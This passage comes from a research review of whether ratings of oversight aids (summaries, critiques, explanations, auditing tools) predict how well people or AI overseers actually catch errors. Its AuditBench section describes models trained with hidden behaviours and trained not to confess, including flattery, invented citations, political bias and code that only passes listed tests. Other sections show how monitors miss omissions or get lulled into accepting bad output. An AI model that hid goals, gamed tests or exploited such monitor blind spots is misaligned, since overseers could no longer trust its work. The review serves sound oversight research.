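The F1 score combines the share of real faces that have a box with the share of boxes that contain a real face. Both AI groups did better work in less time, and the zealous AI saved the most time because annotators can delete a false box much faster than draw a missing one. Yet the three groups' scores on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire about how easy a tool is to use, did not differ significantly, despite a 30% saving in time.

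After several weeks, the researchers took the AI away and had everyone annotate 12 more videos by hand. The annotators had earlier said the AI made the work easier, but those who had used both methods now preferred working by hand in several respects. Xu and colleagues caution that people may simply favour whatever they used last. They also suggest that working with the AI required some annotators to meet a higher standard than they would have chosen for themselves. The annotators earned a fixed hourly wage, so they had little to gain from finishing sooner or doing better work.

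If a developer had dropped the AI because of these preferences, the videos would have taken longer and contained more errors. Developers may be especially likely to make this mistake with an aid for careful checking, because part of its purpose is to make people look at things they would otherwise skip.

### What separates agreement from disagreement

These studies used different tasks, people and questions, so comparing them can only suggest why ratings matched performance in some and not in others. One likely reason is that people could see the aid fail in some studies but not in others. The drone assistants never gave false information and failed mainly by leaving problems out. A participant could discover an omission by finding a critical number on the screen that the assistant had not mentioned. In the food task, a participant who accepted a wrong recommendation had no way of knowing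 it was wrong.

Hidden errors can make a worse aid seem better. The accuracy figures in the food experiment imply that participants agreed with the AI on about 74% of meals when they saw ingredient lists and 68% when they saw photographs. An AI looks reliable to people who rarely disagree with it and don't know the right answers. Part of the extra agreement came from AI errors that participants failed to catch, so those errors may have made the lists more appealing.

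The artificial food task provides weak evidence that knowing the answer can improve ratings. Participants saw the true fat content and preferred explanations that used example photographs, the type that helped others catch more errors in the real task. This may be a coincidence, since there were only two types to choose from and effort could explain the preference equally well. Even knowing the true answer, participants missed flaws in the explanations. When the AI based its decision on the wrong examples or ingredients, they still called them appropriate about half the time.

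Telling people whether their decisions were right can also expose errors, and it seems to affect ratings. In the blood vessel study, users rated the AI's performance 2.45 out of 5 after a stage in which they saw the correct answer to each video. They rated it 3.32 after the next stage, which had no answers, although the AI was right 75% of the time in both. The stage with answers always came first, so some of the rise may reflect growing familiarity. Still, it would be risky to compare the ratings of two aids if only one aid's users saw the answers.

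Feedback alone does not prevent over-reliance. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, and the explanations still seem to have made them less discerning. Learning that the AI is sometimes wrong may lower people's opinion of it without teaching them to recognize its next mistake. Raters comparing aids probably need to know which explanations misled them.

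Effort also matters, but its effect depends on whether people can avoid it. When the task forced participants to study both types of explanation, they preferred the easier type. When they could skip the explanations, most preferred the type that they may not have been checking properly. Das and colleagues cite earlier research in which people gave lower ratings to interfaces that made them think harder. Their own assistant left participants to work out part of each message, but participants did not find it more demanding. The extra work may have been acceptable because it was quick and participants already had the information they needed.

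Jain and colleagues tested whether more effort would reduce the problem by offering participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their judgements were right. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, unaided participants were right 67.1% of the time with the bonus, against 61.4% without it. But participants who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on these sentences than unaided participants with the same bonus. Some explanations evidently mislead even people who are trying hard, and these people have no more reason than anyone else to give the explanations a low rating.

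The wording of the question also matters. In the drone study, ratings of whether the assistant was helpful in a particular scene differed between the two assistants, while answers to general questions about trust and competence did not. Answers to general usability questions also failed to reflect the time that the annotators saved. Ratings are more likely to reflect performance when users are asked about something they have just experienced and can judge. Users usually can't judge whether an explanation led them to accept a wrong answer.

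To test these ideas, researchers could give overseers several aids and, before asking for ratings, show a random half of the overseers which of their decisions had been wrong. If ratings mislead mainly because people do not see their own errors, the ratings from that half should better identify the aids with which people catch the most errors. If both halves still favoured the same unhelpful aids, showing people their mistakes would not be enough, and developers would still have to measure decisions.

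## Summaries and critiques: ratings compared with task results

People who rate an explanation often can't tell whether it has misled them. Summaries and critiques should be easier to rate, because a rater can compare a summary with the original text or look for the flaw a critique describes. These checks seem to improve ratings, but raters can still overlook what an aid leaves out.

### Rating a summary or working from it

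Researchers who study automatic summarization distinguish between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation. *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (ter Hoeve, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2020) explains that intrinsic evaluation assesses qualities such as how informative or fluent a summary is, while extrinsic evaluation measures how well it serves in a task. Researchers mostly choose intrinsic evaluation because it is cheaper. For an oversight aid, intrinsic evaluation corresponds to quality ratings and extrinsic evaluation to measured usefulness.

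Task-based studies are much older than language models. In a 1980 study by Reder and Anderson, cited by ter Hoeve and colleagues, students who used a ready-made summary did better on a range of study activities than students who did not.

In *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) compared eight summarization programs, ranging from GPT-3 to one that copied an article's opening sentences. They assembled 4,000 texts: 400 news articles, a human-written summary of each, and 3,200 summaries by the programs, all of similar length. Twenty graduate students did tasks with either the full article or one summary of it, and nobody saw two versions of the same article.

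| Task | With the full article | With a summary | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about the article (exact answers) | 50.5% | 24.0% | 61% |
| Choose topic tags (F1 score) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 59% |
| Judge how similar two articles are (correlation with the correct scores) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 42% |

Summaries saved time on every task, but people who used them answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as people who read the full article. Pu and colleagues suggest that choosing tags and judging similarity need only an overall impression, and that the detail in a full article may even make these tasks harder. Checking an AI agent's log is usually more like answering questions, since a single wrong step can matter. A summary good enough for sorting logs by topic may therefore be a poor basis for approving one.

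The best summaries for one task were not always the best for another. GPT-3's summaries, which tended to be general, ranked second for choosing tags and second to last for answering questions. Results on these two tasks were almost uncorrelated across systems, so no single quality score could have predicted both well.

The researchers also scored the summaries with 14 automatic metrics, most of which measure how closely a summary matches a human-written one. Across the eight programs, all 14 correlated well with exact answers to questions about the article (0.82 to 0.90). Correlations were lower for tags (0.12 to 0.71) and similarity (−0.09 to 0.51). The metrics predicted task results much less well for individual summaries than for whole programs.

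The correlations for tags may be low because the programs' exact-match scores on that task differed by less than three percentage points, which left little for any metric to predict. Correlations across only eight programs are also unstable. These were automatic metrics, so the study doesn't show how well human ratings would have predicted those scores.

### Human ratings and newer models

Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings in *DistillNote*. They had language models write three types of summary of hospital admission notes, then trained models to identify patients with heart failure from each type. The last row of the table gives the chance that a model ranked a random patient with heart failure above a random patient without it.

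| | Full note | One-step summary | Structured summary | Distilled summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 412 | 262 | 195 | 87 |
| Correct ranking of patients | 93.9% | 92.7% | 92.1% | 90.0% |

An LLM judge rated one-step summaries highest for relevance and for supporting medical decisions. On both criteria, clinicians preferred them to distilled summaries in 9 of 12 comparisons. These ratings matched the task results, in which one-step summaries worked best. But on factual accuracy the judge favoured distilled summaries, which worked worst. This is probably because they are a third as long, so they have less room for false statements but also leave out more of what matters. The result is only suggestive, because there were three types of summary and no doctors made the predictions, but it shows that the choice of criterion can change which aid is rated best.

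A general preference can hide the same trade-off. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people rated human-written summaries as more informative and faithful than those of five recent models, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. But they found the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 more coherent than the human ones. A developer who asked only which summary people preferred might choose the more coherent one without learning that people found it less informative.

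LLM judges may not even predict preferences. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) compared automatic scores with readers' choices between summaries. Judges based on Llama 3.3 averaged −0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Giving judges a profile of the reader did not help.

### Summaries of what an agent did

The most relevant test for overseers of AI agents comes from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Before building the display described earlier, they tried summarizing a web-browsing agent's work as a flowchart of its steps, as a short text with links to screenshots, and as a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people used all three designs and decided whether the agent's answers were correct. They then ranked the three designs and the agent's full log.

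| | Flowchart | Linked text | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Average rank for preference (1 is best) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |
| Average rank for help with checking (1 is best) | 3.25 | 2.50 | 2.25 |

People ranked the three designs in the same order as the share of errors caught with each. This supports using ratings, but only weakly. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, and each design was used on different tasks, so the checklist may have had easier ones.

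Participants' comments help explain the result. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and the flowchart drew the most attention to that process. One participant ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other designs gave an impression of confidence that the agent's work didn't justify.

With the final display, which combined a checklist with the full log, participants who accepted a wrong answer had an average confidence of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 without the display. The researchers suspect the green check marks raised confidence. They had based the marks on the agent's own account, so a requirement got one even if the agent was wrong to report it as met. Someone who rated the checklist without reading the log couldn't notice such errors, and an AI investigator that relies on summaries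 of audit transcripts faces a similar danger.

### Critiques that help people find flaws

A critique points the overseer to a particular flaw. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an early OpenAI study, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked labelers to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries of long passages. Half of the time, the labelers also saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

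Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading. The labelers who wrote them hid a flaw in each one and later checked whether other labelers had found it.

| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of labelers' critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The increase from 27% to 45% is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The share of valid critiques hardly changed, which suggests that labelers were not accepting whatever the model offered. But they submitted more critiques overall, so the figures imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Every summary in this test contained a flaw, so the test can't show how often the model would lead people to criticize a perfect one.

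Labelers also rated critiques directly and judged the model's critiques helpful much less often than critiques written by people. Yet the model's critiques led to a two-thirds increase in the share of hidden flaws that people found. A critique can be useful without matching a person's best work if it points out something the overseer would have missed. However, the experiment tested help from only one model, so it doesn't show whether critics with higher ratings help people more.

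### Rating critiques of code

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI had trained to criticize code. Contractors compared four critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them. They scored each from 1 to 7 on four points:

- whether it covered all the clear and severe problems
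- whether it caught a particular known bug
- whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints ("nitpicks")
- how helpful it was overall

Contractors had inserted some of the known bugs into ChatGPT's code, and earlier reviewers had found others that ChatGPT had made itself. The raters saw a description of the bug, so they only had to check whether the critique mentioned it. This makes the score more reliable than a general impression, but it still doesn't measure usefulness, because it doesn't show whether someone reading the critique would believe it and reject the code.

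The researchers compared critiques by people, by prompted ChatGPT, by CriticGPT, and by people who started from CriticGPT's draft.

| Measure | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, inserted bugs | CriticGPT, ChatGPT, people |
| Inserted bugs caught | CriticGPT, ChatGPT, people |
| Severe problems covered, natural bugs | CriticGPT and people using it (about equal), people alone |
| Fewest invented bugs and nitpicks, natural bugs | People alone, people using CriticGPT, CriticGPT, ChatGPT |

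The models' critiques did better than people's on both rater preference and bug detection. Raters preferred them in over 80% of comparisons involving inserted bugs and 63% of those involving natural ones. But people's critiques, which detected the fewest bugs, also made the fewest false claims. Combining people with CriticGPT kept most of the model's coverage while reducing false claims.

The agreement is also weaker evidence for ratings than it looks, because the same contractors gave both scores after reading about the bug and were instructed to favour accurate and comprehensive critiques. Raters agreed with one another less when they had no description of a known bug. McAleese and colleagues had inserted bugs partly because they expected raters to have trouble checking obscure claims and noticing important problems that a critique had missed.

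CriticGPT could produce longer or shorter critiques. To choose among 28 candidates, the researchers picked the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + k × number of passages criticized,

where a larger k favours longer critiques. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. The researchers did not know which balance would help human reviewers most, because finding out would have required separate, expensive experiments at each setting. Ratings alone could not settle the question.

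In another test, CriticGPT reviewed answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Some of this difference must come from selection, since the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged. The critiques may also have made reviewers more willing to find fault.

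Later work with newer models suggests that a highly rated critique may be no more useful than a lower-rated one. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) had one model criticize a piece of writing and another revise it. An LLM judge consistently rated larger critics higher, but on average their critiques led to little extra improvement. A larger reviser made better use of the same critique. The revisions were scored by an automatic evaluator and no people took part, but the same could easily happen with human reviewers, since a correct critique that takes an hour of specialist work to confirm may be useless to someone with five minutes.

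### What developers' reactions leave out

In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) described an AI critic that reviews every code change in OpenAI's internal repositories. Over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. These developers know the code and have to work with the result, so their reactions are in some ways better than ratings by paid outsiders. Even experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired as evaluators found it hard to judge comments on code that was not their own.

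But developers can react only to comments the model makes, so a bug it misses gets no thumbs up or thumbs down. In an invented example, two reviewing models check code that contains 100 serious bugs, and developers react positively to every comment that describes a real bug.

| | Cautious reviewer | Thorough reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 40 | 120 |
| Comments that describe a real bug | 36 | 84 |
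| Positive reactions | 90% | 70% |
| Bugs missed | 64 | 16 |

The cautious reviewer gets a better reaction rate but misses four times as many bugs. A developer can improve the rate by telling a model to report only the problems it is most sure of. Trębacz described this setting as a deliberate choice, made because programmers soon ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. The choice may be sensible, but the reaction rate then can't show whether the code is safe.

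Reactions to the comments can also be wrong. Trębacz recalled several comments that seemed mistaken until an hour of investigation showed they were right. A developer in more of a hurry would have given a useful warning a thumbs down.

Missed bugs become more dangerous if people stop looking for them. Trębacz said that some developers were starting to treat the model's approval as proof that code was safe to release. Codex both writes and reviews the code, so the code might contain mistakes that the reviewer tends to overlook. OpenAI tracks how often comments lead to changes and how often problems get through. The second figure is closer to measured usefulness, though it includes only problems that someone eventually finds.

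### Why omissions are hard to rate

LLM judges have particular trouble with omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this in notes that AI systems write from recorded medical consultations. They made 500 pairs, each with a complete note and a copy containing one error, and gave the judge the consultation transcript.

When the error was an added or altered statement, eight versions of the judge scored the faulty note below its twin 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A Gemini judge also showed this gap.

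Telling the judge to look for missing information mostly made it more suspicious of every note. Asking it to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one worked much better. The last column of the table gives sensitivity, calculated from the published rates using the formula from signal detection theory.

| Judge's task | Notes with omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged | Sensitivity (d′) |
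|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the transcript supports everything in the note | 9.6% | 8.9% | 0.04 |
| Also check whether anything important is missing | 40.3% | 31.8% | 0.23 |
| List the facts, then check each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.24 |
| List and check the facts in a single response | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.20 |

The two methods that list facts also gave the judge more room to work, but Fox and colleagues attribute about a third of the improvement to the list itself and the rest to requiring a separate verdict on each fact. The list gives the judge specific facts to look for, which helps with omissions because they leave no text to examine. Even the better methods missed more than 60% of the faulty notes.

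Comparing a summary with one written by an expert doesn't solve the problem, because experts leave things out too. Fox and colleagues checked 98 reference notes by clinicians against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Missing facts were the most common discrepancy in the larger of the two collections. A metric that rewards similarity to such a note won't penalize a summary for leaving out the same facts.

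It is less clear that people find omissions harder to notice than other errors. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, suggests that omissions may be harder to notice because clinicians have to recognize what is absent. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other mistakes, roughly a quarter to a third of each. That experiment used messages to patients, which are shorter and simpler than a long agent log.

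People can often confirm an omission once something points it out. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a program that learned from clinicians' past summaries which sentences in a medical record tend to matter. It lists any such sentences that a new summary doesn't cover. In a blinded review of 25 hospital stays, its lists contained an average of 5.6 important omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians confirmed, compared with 3.3 for a more expensive check by a language model. The critiques in OpenAI's 2022 experiment probably helped in a similar way, since most pointed out something that a summary had left out.

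Developers can use the same approach when they rate oversight aids. They can have raters check each claim in a summary or critique against the source instead of giving a general score, then go through a list of facts or bugs that the aid should have mentioned. Preparing the list takes much the same work as preparing known answers for an experiment, but developers don't have to recruit overseers for every version. The score would show what the aid contains and lacks, but not whether a busy reviewer reads the important line, believes it and rejects the work.

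## Tools and explanations used by AI overseers

Language models that act as overseers cost little and can repeat the same kind of review thousands of times, which people rarely can. In an auditing game, a team tries to discover a behaviour that researchers have trained into a model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that such games need auditors with time to spare, and that people can't play again once they have learned the answer. Three of four human teams found the hidden objective in one earlier game, but four teams are far too few to compare a dozen tools.

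Companies already use models to review code and monitor agents, so testing an aid with the same model measures how it affects oversight that actually takes place. The test is weaker evidence about whether the aid helps people, because a model reads every line it receives, doesn't get tired, and can interpret a table of figures that most readers couldn't. A model may also be confused by things that a person would ignore. If an aid doesn't help a model, that is a reason to test it with people, but it doesn't predict the result.

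### Searching for planted behaviours

AuditBench contains 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training models either on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which gives four models for each behaviour.

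The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the target, and it has an extra tool in 12 of the 13 configurations. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it lists ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another language model checks whether any of them matches it. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each target with each configuration, 11,648 in all.

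Three of the tools make the target produce text in an unusual way, which can bring out things it has learned not to reveal. In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering in a chat. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator writes the beginning of the target's reply. Each tool also has a version in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and returns all the results.

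| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The summaries came from Petri, an automated auditor that had already tested each target in several hundred conversations. The investigator could read summaries of the 50 most worrying or bizarre ones. Honesty steering is meant to make the target's answers more honest by adding a pattern to its internal activity. The investigator did better without these aids.

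### Two tests without an investigator

Running the investigator for every design decision was too expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools with two cheaper tests. Both are "static", meaning that a language model examines a fixed set of the tool's outputs and nobody uses the tool to investigate anything.

In the *single-turn* test, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads all the outputs in one prompt and makes ten guesses, which the researchers score the same way as the investigator's.

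In the *strong evidence* test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a description of the planted behaviour and judges each of the tool's outputs separately. An output counts as strong evidence if it practically reveals the behaviour, or if it points to the right area so that follow-up questions would probably uncover it. Outputs do not count if they are vague or too subtle for an auditor scanning many outputs to notice. A tool passes on a given target if at least 10% of its outputs count, and its score is the share of targets on which it passes.

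The strong evidence test is a quality rating made under unusually good conditions. The judge knows the right answer, has a clear standard, and allows for an auditor's limited attention. The single-turn test is closer to measured usefulness because a reader has to reach a conclusion, but the reader can't choose how to use the tool or follow up on the tool's output.

Tools that did well on these tests did not always help the investigator, a problem that Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, the researchers had tuned the strength of honesty steering on 12 of the targets, using the strong evidence standard and checking that the text stayed coherent, but it was the worst of all the tools with the investigator. One likely reason is that steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. In the static test, a false admission counts as no worse than an uninformative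 output, but an investigator may spend the rest of its time following up the admission.

### Why useful output went to waste

Sheshadri and colleagues give three explanations for the gap. One is that investigators underuse good tools. Investigators given plain text completion didn't use it at all in two thirds of runs. Those given prefilling often made the target begin with words it would probably have said anyway. The helper versions did much better because they wrote many varied prompts for the investigator. A static test can't detect this problem because the researchers choose the inputs.

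A tool can also distract investigators from a method that was working. Investigators who had Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of these investigators used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which investigators without the summaries almost never considered. The summaries did help with some behaviours, such as deferring to users, which investigators found in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without. But they found a model's concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 without.

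Finally, recognizing evidence is easier than working out what it is evidence of. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the listed tests. One tool correctly pointed to programming problems and their input and output formats, but investigators then asked general questions about coding and puzzles. Another group grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for flattery. The strong evidence judge knows the behaviour in advance, so it never has to make this inference. Giving raters the right answer helps them spot flaws in an aid, but it can also make the aid seem clearer to them than it would to someone without the answer.

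The results also depended on how the researchers trained the targets. Averaged across tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time on targets trained with documents and the weaker training against confession, but 22.2% of the time on those trained with conversations and the stronger training. On these harder targets, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. A team that validated a tool on the easier targets would therefore have been wrong to rely on it for the harder ones.

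The investigator was a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable ones may need less help to use a tool well.

### Highly rated explanations that did not help

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) began with a type of explanation that LLM judges in an earlier study had rated 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility.

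The explanations were about a program that forecasts a French household's weekly electricity use. For each of 60 weeks, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 received the program's inputs, its forecast, and how much each input had raised or lowered the forecast. Each model turned this into a short plain-language explanation. The same two models then acted as readers and made 2,730 judgements in five experiments.

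| Reader's task | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in an experiment with a placebo | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change if an input changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge the error after studying five earlier weeks, with or without explanations of those weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
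| Recognize a sound forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognize a forecast based on corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the gains was statistically significant, but some results are too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit. On the task of predicting changes to the forecast, the confidence interval extends to a gain of nearly 20 points. The experiments included many judgements but covered only 60 different weeks.

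It's also unsurprising that the explanations added little, because the readers already had all the figures that the explanations described. Guo and colleagues' proof implies that an ideal reader would gain nothing from such explanations. They were written for people who can't interpret the figures, and those people might benefit more than a language model does. The study shows that a high rating doesn't guarantee usefulness, but it can't show whether higher-rated explanations are more useful than lower-rated ones, because all its explanations were of a highly rated type.

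For the placebo, Lukassen and colleagues gave readers an explanation of a different week. Accuracy was 45.8%, about the same as with the right explanation or none. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. The researchers conclude that adding text raised confidence regardless of its content. The evidence is thin, since the increases were small and the one for the placebo fell just short of statistical significance. Still, a placebo tests whether readers use an explanation's content, as the random highlighting did in the hotel review experiment.

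The clearest harm came when the researchers corrupted the data by making past electricity use look too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. The explanations described the resulting forecasts as if nothing were wrong, and readers flagged only half as many of them as unreliable. Lukassen and colleagues interpret this as a loss of ability to detect bad forecasts. Signal detection theory suggests something different:

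| | Corrupted forecasts flagged | Sound forecasts flagged | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 30.0% | 5.0% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| With explanations | 15.0% | 1.7% | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Readers could tell sound forecasts from bad ones about equally well with and without explanations. But the explanations made them more willing to accept any forecast, sound or bad, roughly tripling the odds that they would call it reliable. This estimate is imprecise because readers flagged only ten sound forecasts in total. Readers missed 85% of the bad forecasts with explanations, compared with 70% without them. If the problem is how readily readers accept forecasts, telling them to be more suspicious might help as much as writing better explanations.

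GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are now old models. Newer models might detect that a household's winter electricity use looks far too low, either when writing the explanation or when reading it.

### Detailed accounts that cause false alarms

Extra text can also shift the criterion in the opposite direction. In the restaurant recommendation experiment described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that model overseers rejected more good recommendations when they saw a detailed account of how an assistant had supposedly checked them. The most elaborate account went through every requirement and claimed that the assistant had double-checked one of them. For a bad recommendation, this was the requirement that the restaurant failed to meet.

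The five overseers differed greatly, which the pooled figures do not show. False alarms rose relatively little for the two Claude Opus models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. The other three were much more affected, and the table shows how often they rejected good recommendations. In half of the trials, the customer reviews used as evidence were labeled by restaurant.

| Overseer | No account, no labels | Elaborate account, no labels | No account, labels | Elaborate account, labels |
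|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Without labels, about 60% of the reasons overseers gave for rejecting good recommendations were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labels eliminated this complaint and greatly reduced false alarms. But even with labels, these three overseers rejected more good work as the account became more detailed. In many of their remaining reasons, they treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed it. This may be because a longer list of claims gives a cautious overseer more to find unproven.

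The overseers had become more suspicious, not less competent, which accuracy alone would not show. When they rejected a bad recommendation, they almost always named the right fault. A developer therefore needs to label the evidence, shorten the account or tell the overseer how much proof to require, rather than look for a more capable model. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of good and bad recommendations, a detailed account is worth having only if a missed error is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

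Nobody rated the accounts in this experiment, but a rubric that rewards a complete description of every check would favour the elaborate version. When Qwen was the overseer, its confidence would not have helped anyone spot its wrong rejections either, because it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. The experiment used only 19 tasks about restaurants, so the size of the effect may be quite different elsewhere.

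### Scores for explanations of a model's internals

Some oversight aids describe what is happening inside a model, so raters have no text to check the description against. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks each list down into a few active "features" out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognizable, such as cake or computer code. Another model then writes a short description of each feature based on passages where it is active.

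Researchers usually rate these descriptions automatically. A judge model reads a description and predicts which new passages will activate the feature. The interpretability score is the share of predictions that are right. It doesn't measure whether the description or the feature helps anyone with a task.

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the interpretability of sparse autoencoders with their usefulness for one practical task, steering. Steering changes what a model writes about by strengthening a feature while the model writes. They trained 90 autoencoders on three models, and an LLM judge scored the steered text on whether it contained the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently.

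Autoencoders with higher interpretability scores tended to be better for steering, but the link was weak. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). In about 65% of pairs, therefore, the more interpretable autoencoder was also better for steering. The link was clearest for autoencoders with the fewest active features (tau = 0.54) and seemed to disappear for those with the most, although each of these groups contained only 15 autoencoders.

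To find features that steer well, Wang and colleagues then selected those that most changed the model's next-word predictions. Among these, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero, so the interpretability score was least informative about the features that someone would most want to use. The study is only indirect evidence about oversight, because steering controls a model rather than checking its work, and steering success was itself scored by an LLM judge.

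Noise in a rating can also weaken its link to usefulness. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random choice of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording. Together, these choices affected interpretability scores more than the autoencoder's design. With one common method, the choice of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation in scores on a small model, and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%. Average scores were fairly stable, but on three of the four metrics, the ten best features from different random draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance. An overseer who inspected only the top-rated features could therefore be looking at an almost arbitrary selection.

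### Passing the test without reading the explanation

A high score doesn't guarantee that an explanation contains useful information. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a test in which a judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit a feature's description. On the website Neuronpedia, which stores many such tests, most passages that activate a feature are 17 tokens long and centred on the token where the feature is strongest. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over passages that did and did not activate the feature, compared with 83.8% for language models that had read the descriptions.

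The website had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the marks on passages that did not activate the feature were instead placed at random, the rule's expected accuracy would be 88.0%. But another rule that only counts the marks, regardless of where they are, reached 96.9%.

The language models may not have taken the same shortcut, since they rarely followed the ninth token in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. But the score can't distinguish a judge that understands a good description from one that has noticed how the test is constructed.

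Chen's solution is to cut passages at random points and check whether a judge predicts a feature's activity less accurately when given a different feature's description. On such passages, one judge's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the feature's real activity when it had the right description and 0.013 when it had the wrong one, so in that test the score did depend on what the description said. Anyone who rates oversight aids automatically could run the same check by shuffling the explanations between cases. If the ratings barely change, they don't measure whether an explanation fits its case.

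### Descriptions that a second model turns back into numbers

A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, describes activations in ordinary sentences instead of a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built an NLA from two language models. One generates a description of an activation, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. The researchers train the two models together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original.

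This training produces an automatic score that needs no judge, the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the activation, ĥ is its reconstruction from the text, h̄ is the average activation, and E is the average over many examples. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the description was no more help than always guessing the average. The NLAs for Anthropic's models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

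The score rewards text that lets the second model recover the numbers, whether or not the text is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, but made many false claims about the text the model was reading, at a rate that stayed roughly flat. One description of a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a particular set of royal annals that did not appear in the passage. Removing true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but only on average, so the score is a poor way to check a single claim. The researchers recommend trusting broad themes more than details and giving more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

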